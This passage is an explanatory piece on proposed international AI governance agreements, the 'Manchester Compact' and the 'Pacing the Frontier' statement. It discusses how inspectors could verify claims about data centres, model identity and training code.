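In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Governments could agree to all of this without sharing any hardware, since each could appoint independent auditors for its own companies. They would need stronger evidence only to convince a rival that suspected the auditors of helping to hide something.

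*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement requesting tools to pace automated AI development, is more demanding. Its 1,171 signatories are from leading AI companies and include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement calls for an international effort because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

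The request does not specify the tools. Amodo, which builds some of them, gives three examples of claims that a state might have to prove:

- Its computers are only running models, not training them.
- The model they run is one that has passed certain tests.
- Training follows agreed code and data.

Inspectors could check much of a claim that a data centre is not training models, at least for large models, by confirming that its groups of chips have only slow connections between them. To confirm which model is running or what code is training it, they would have to check the calculations, either by rerunning them or by relying on reports from chips they trusted. An agreement to pace AI development could therefore start by reserving some data centres for running existing models, while engineers worked on ways to check the rest.
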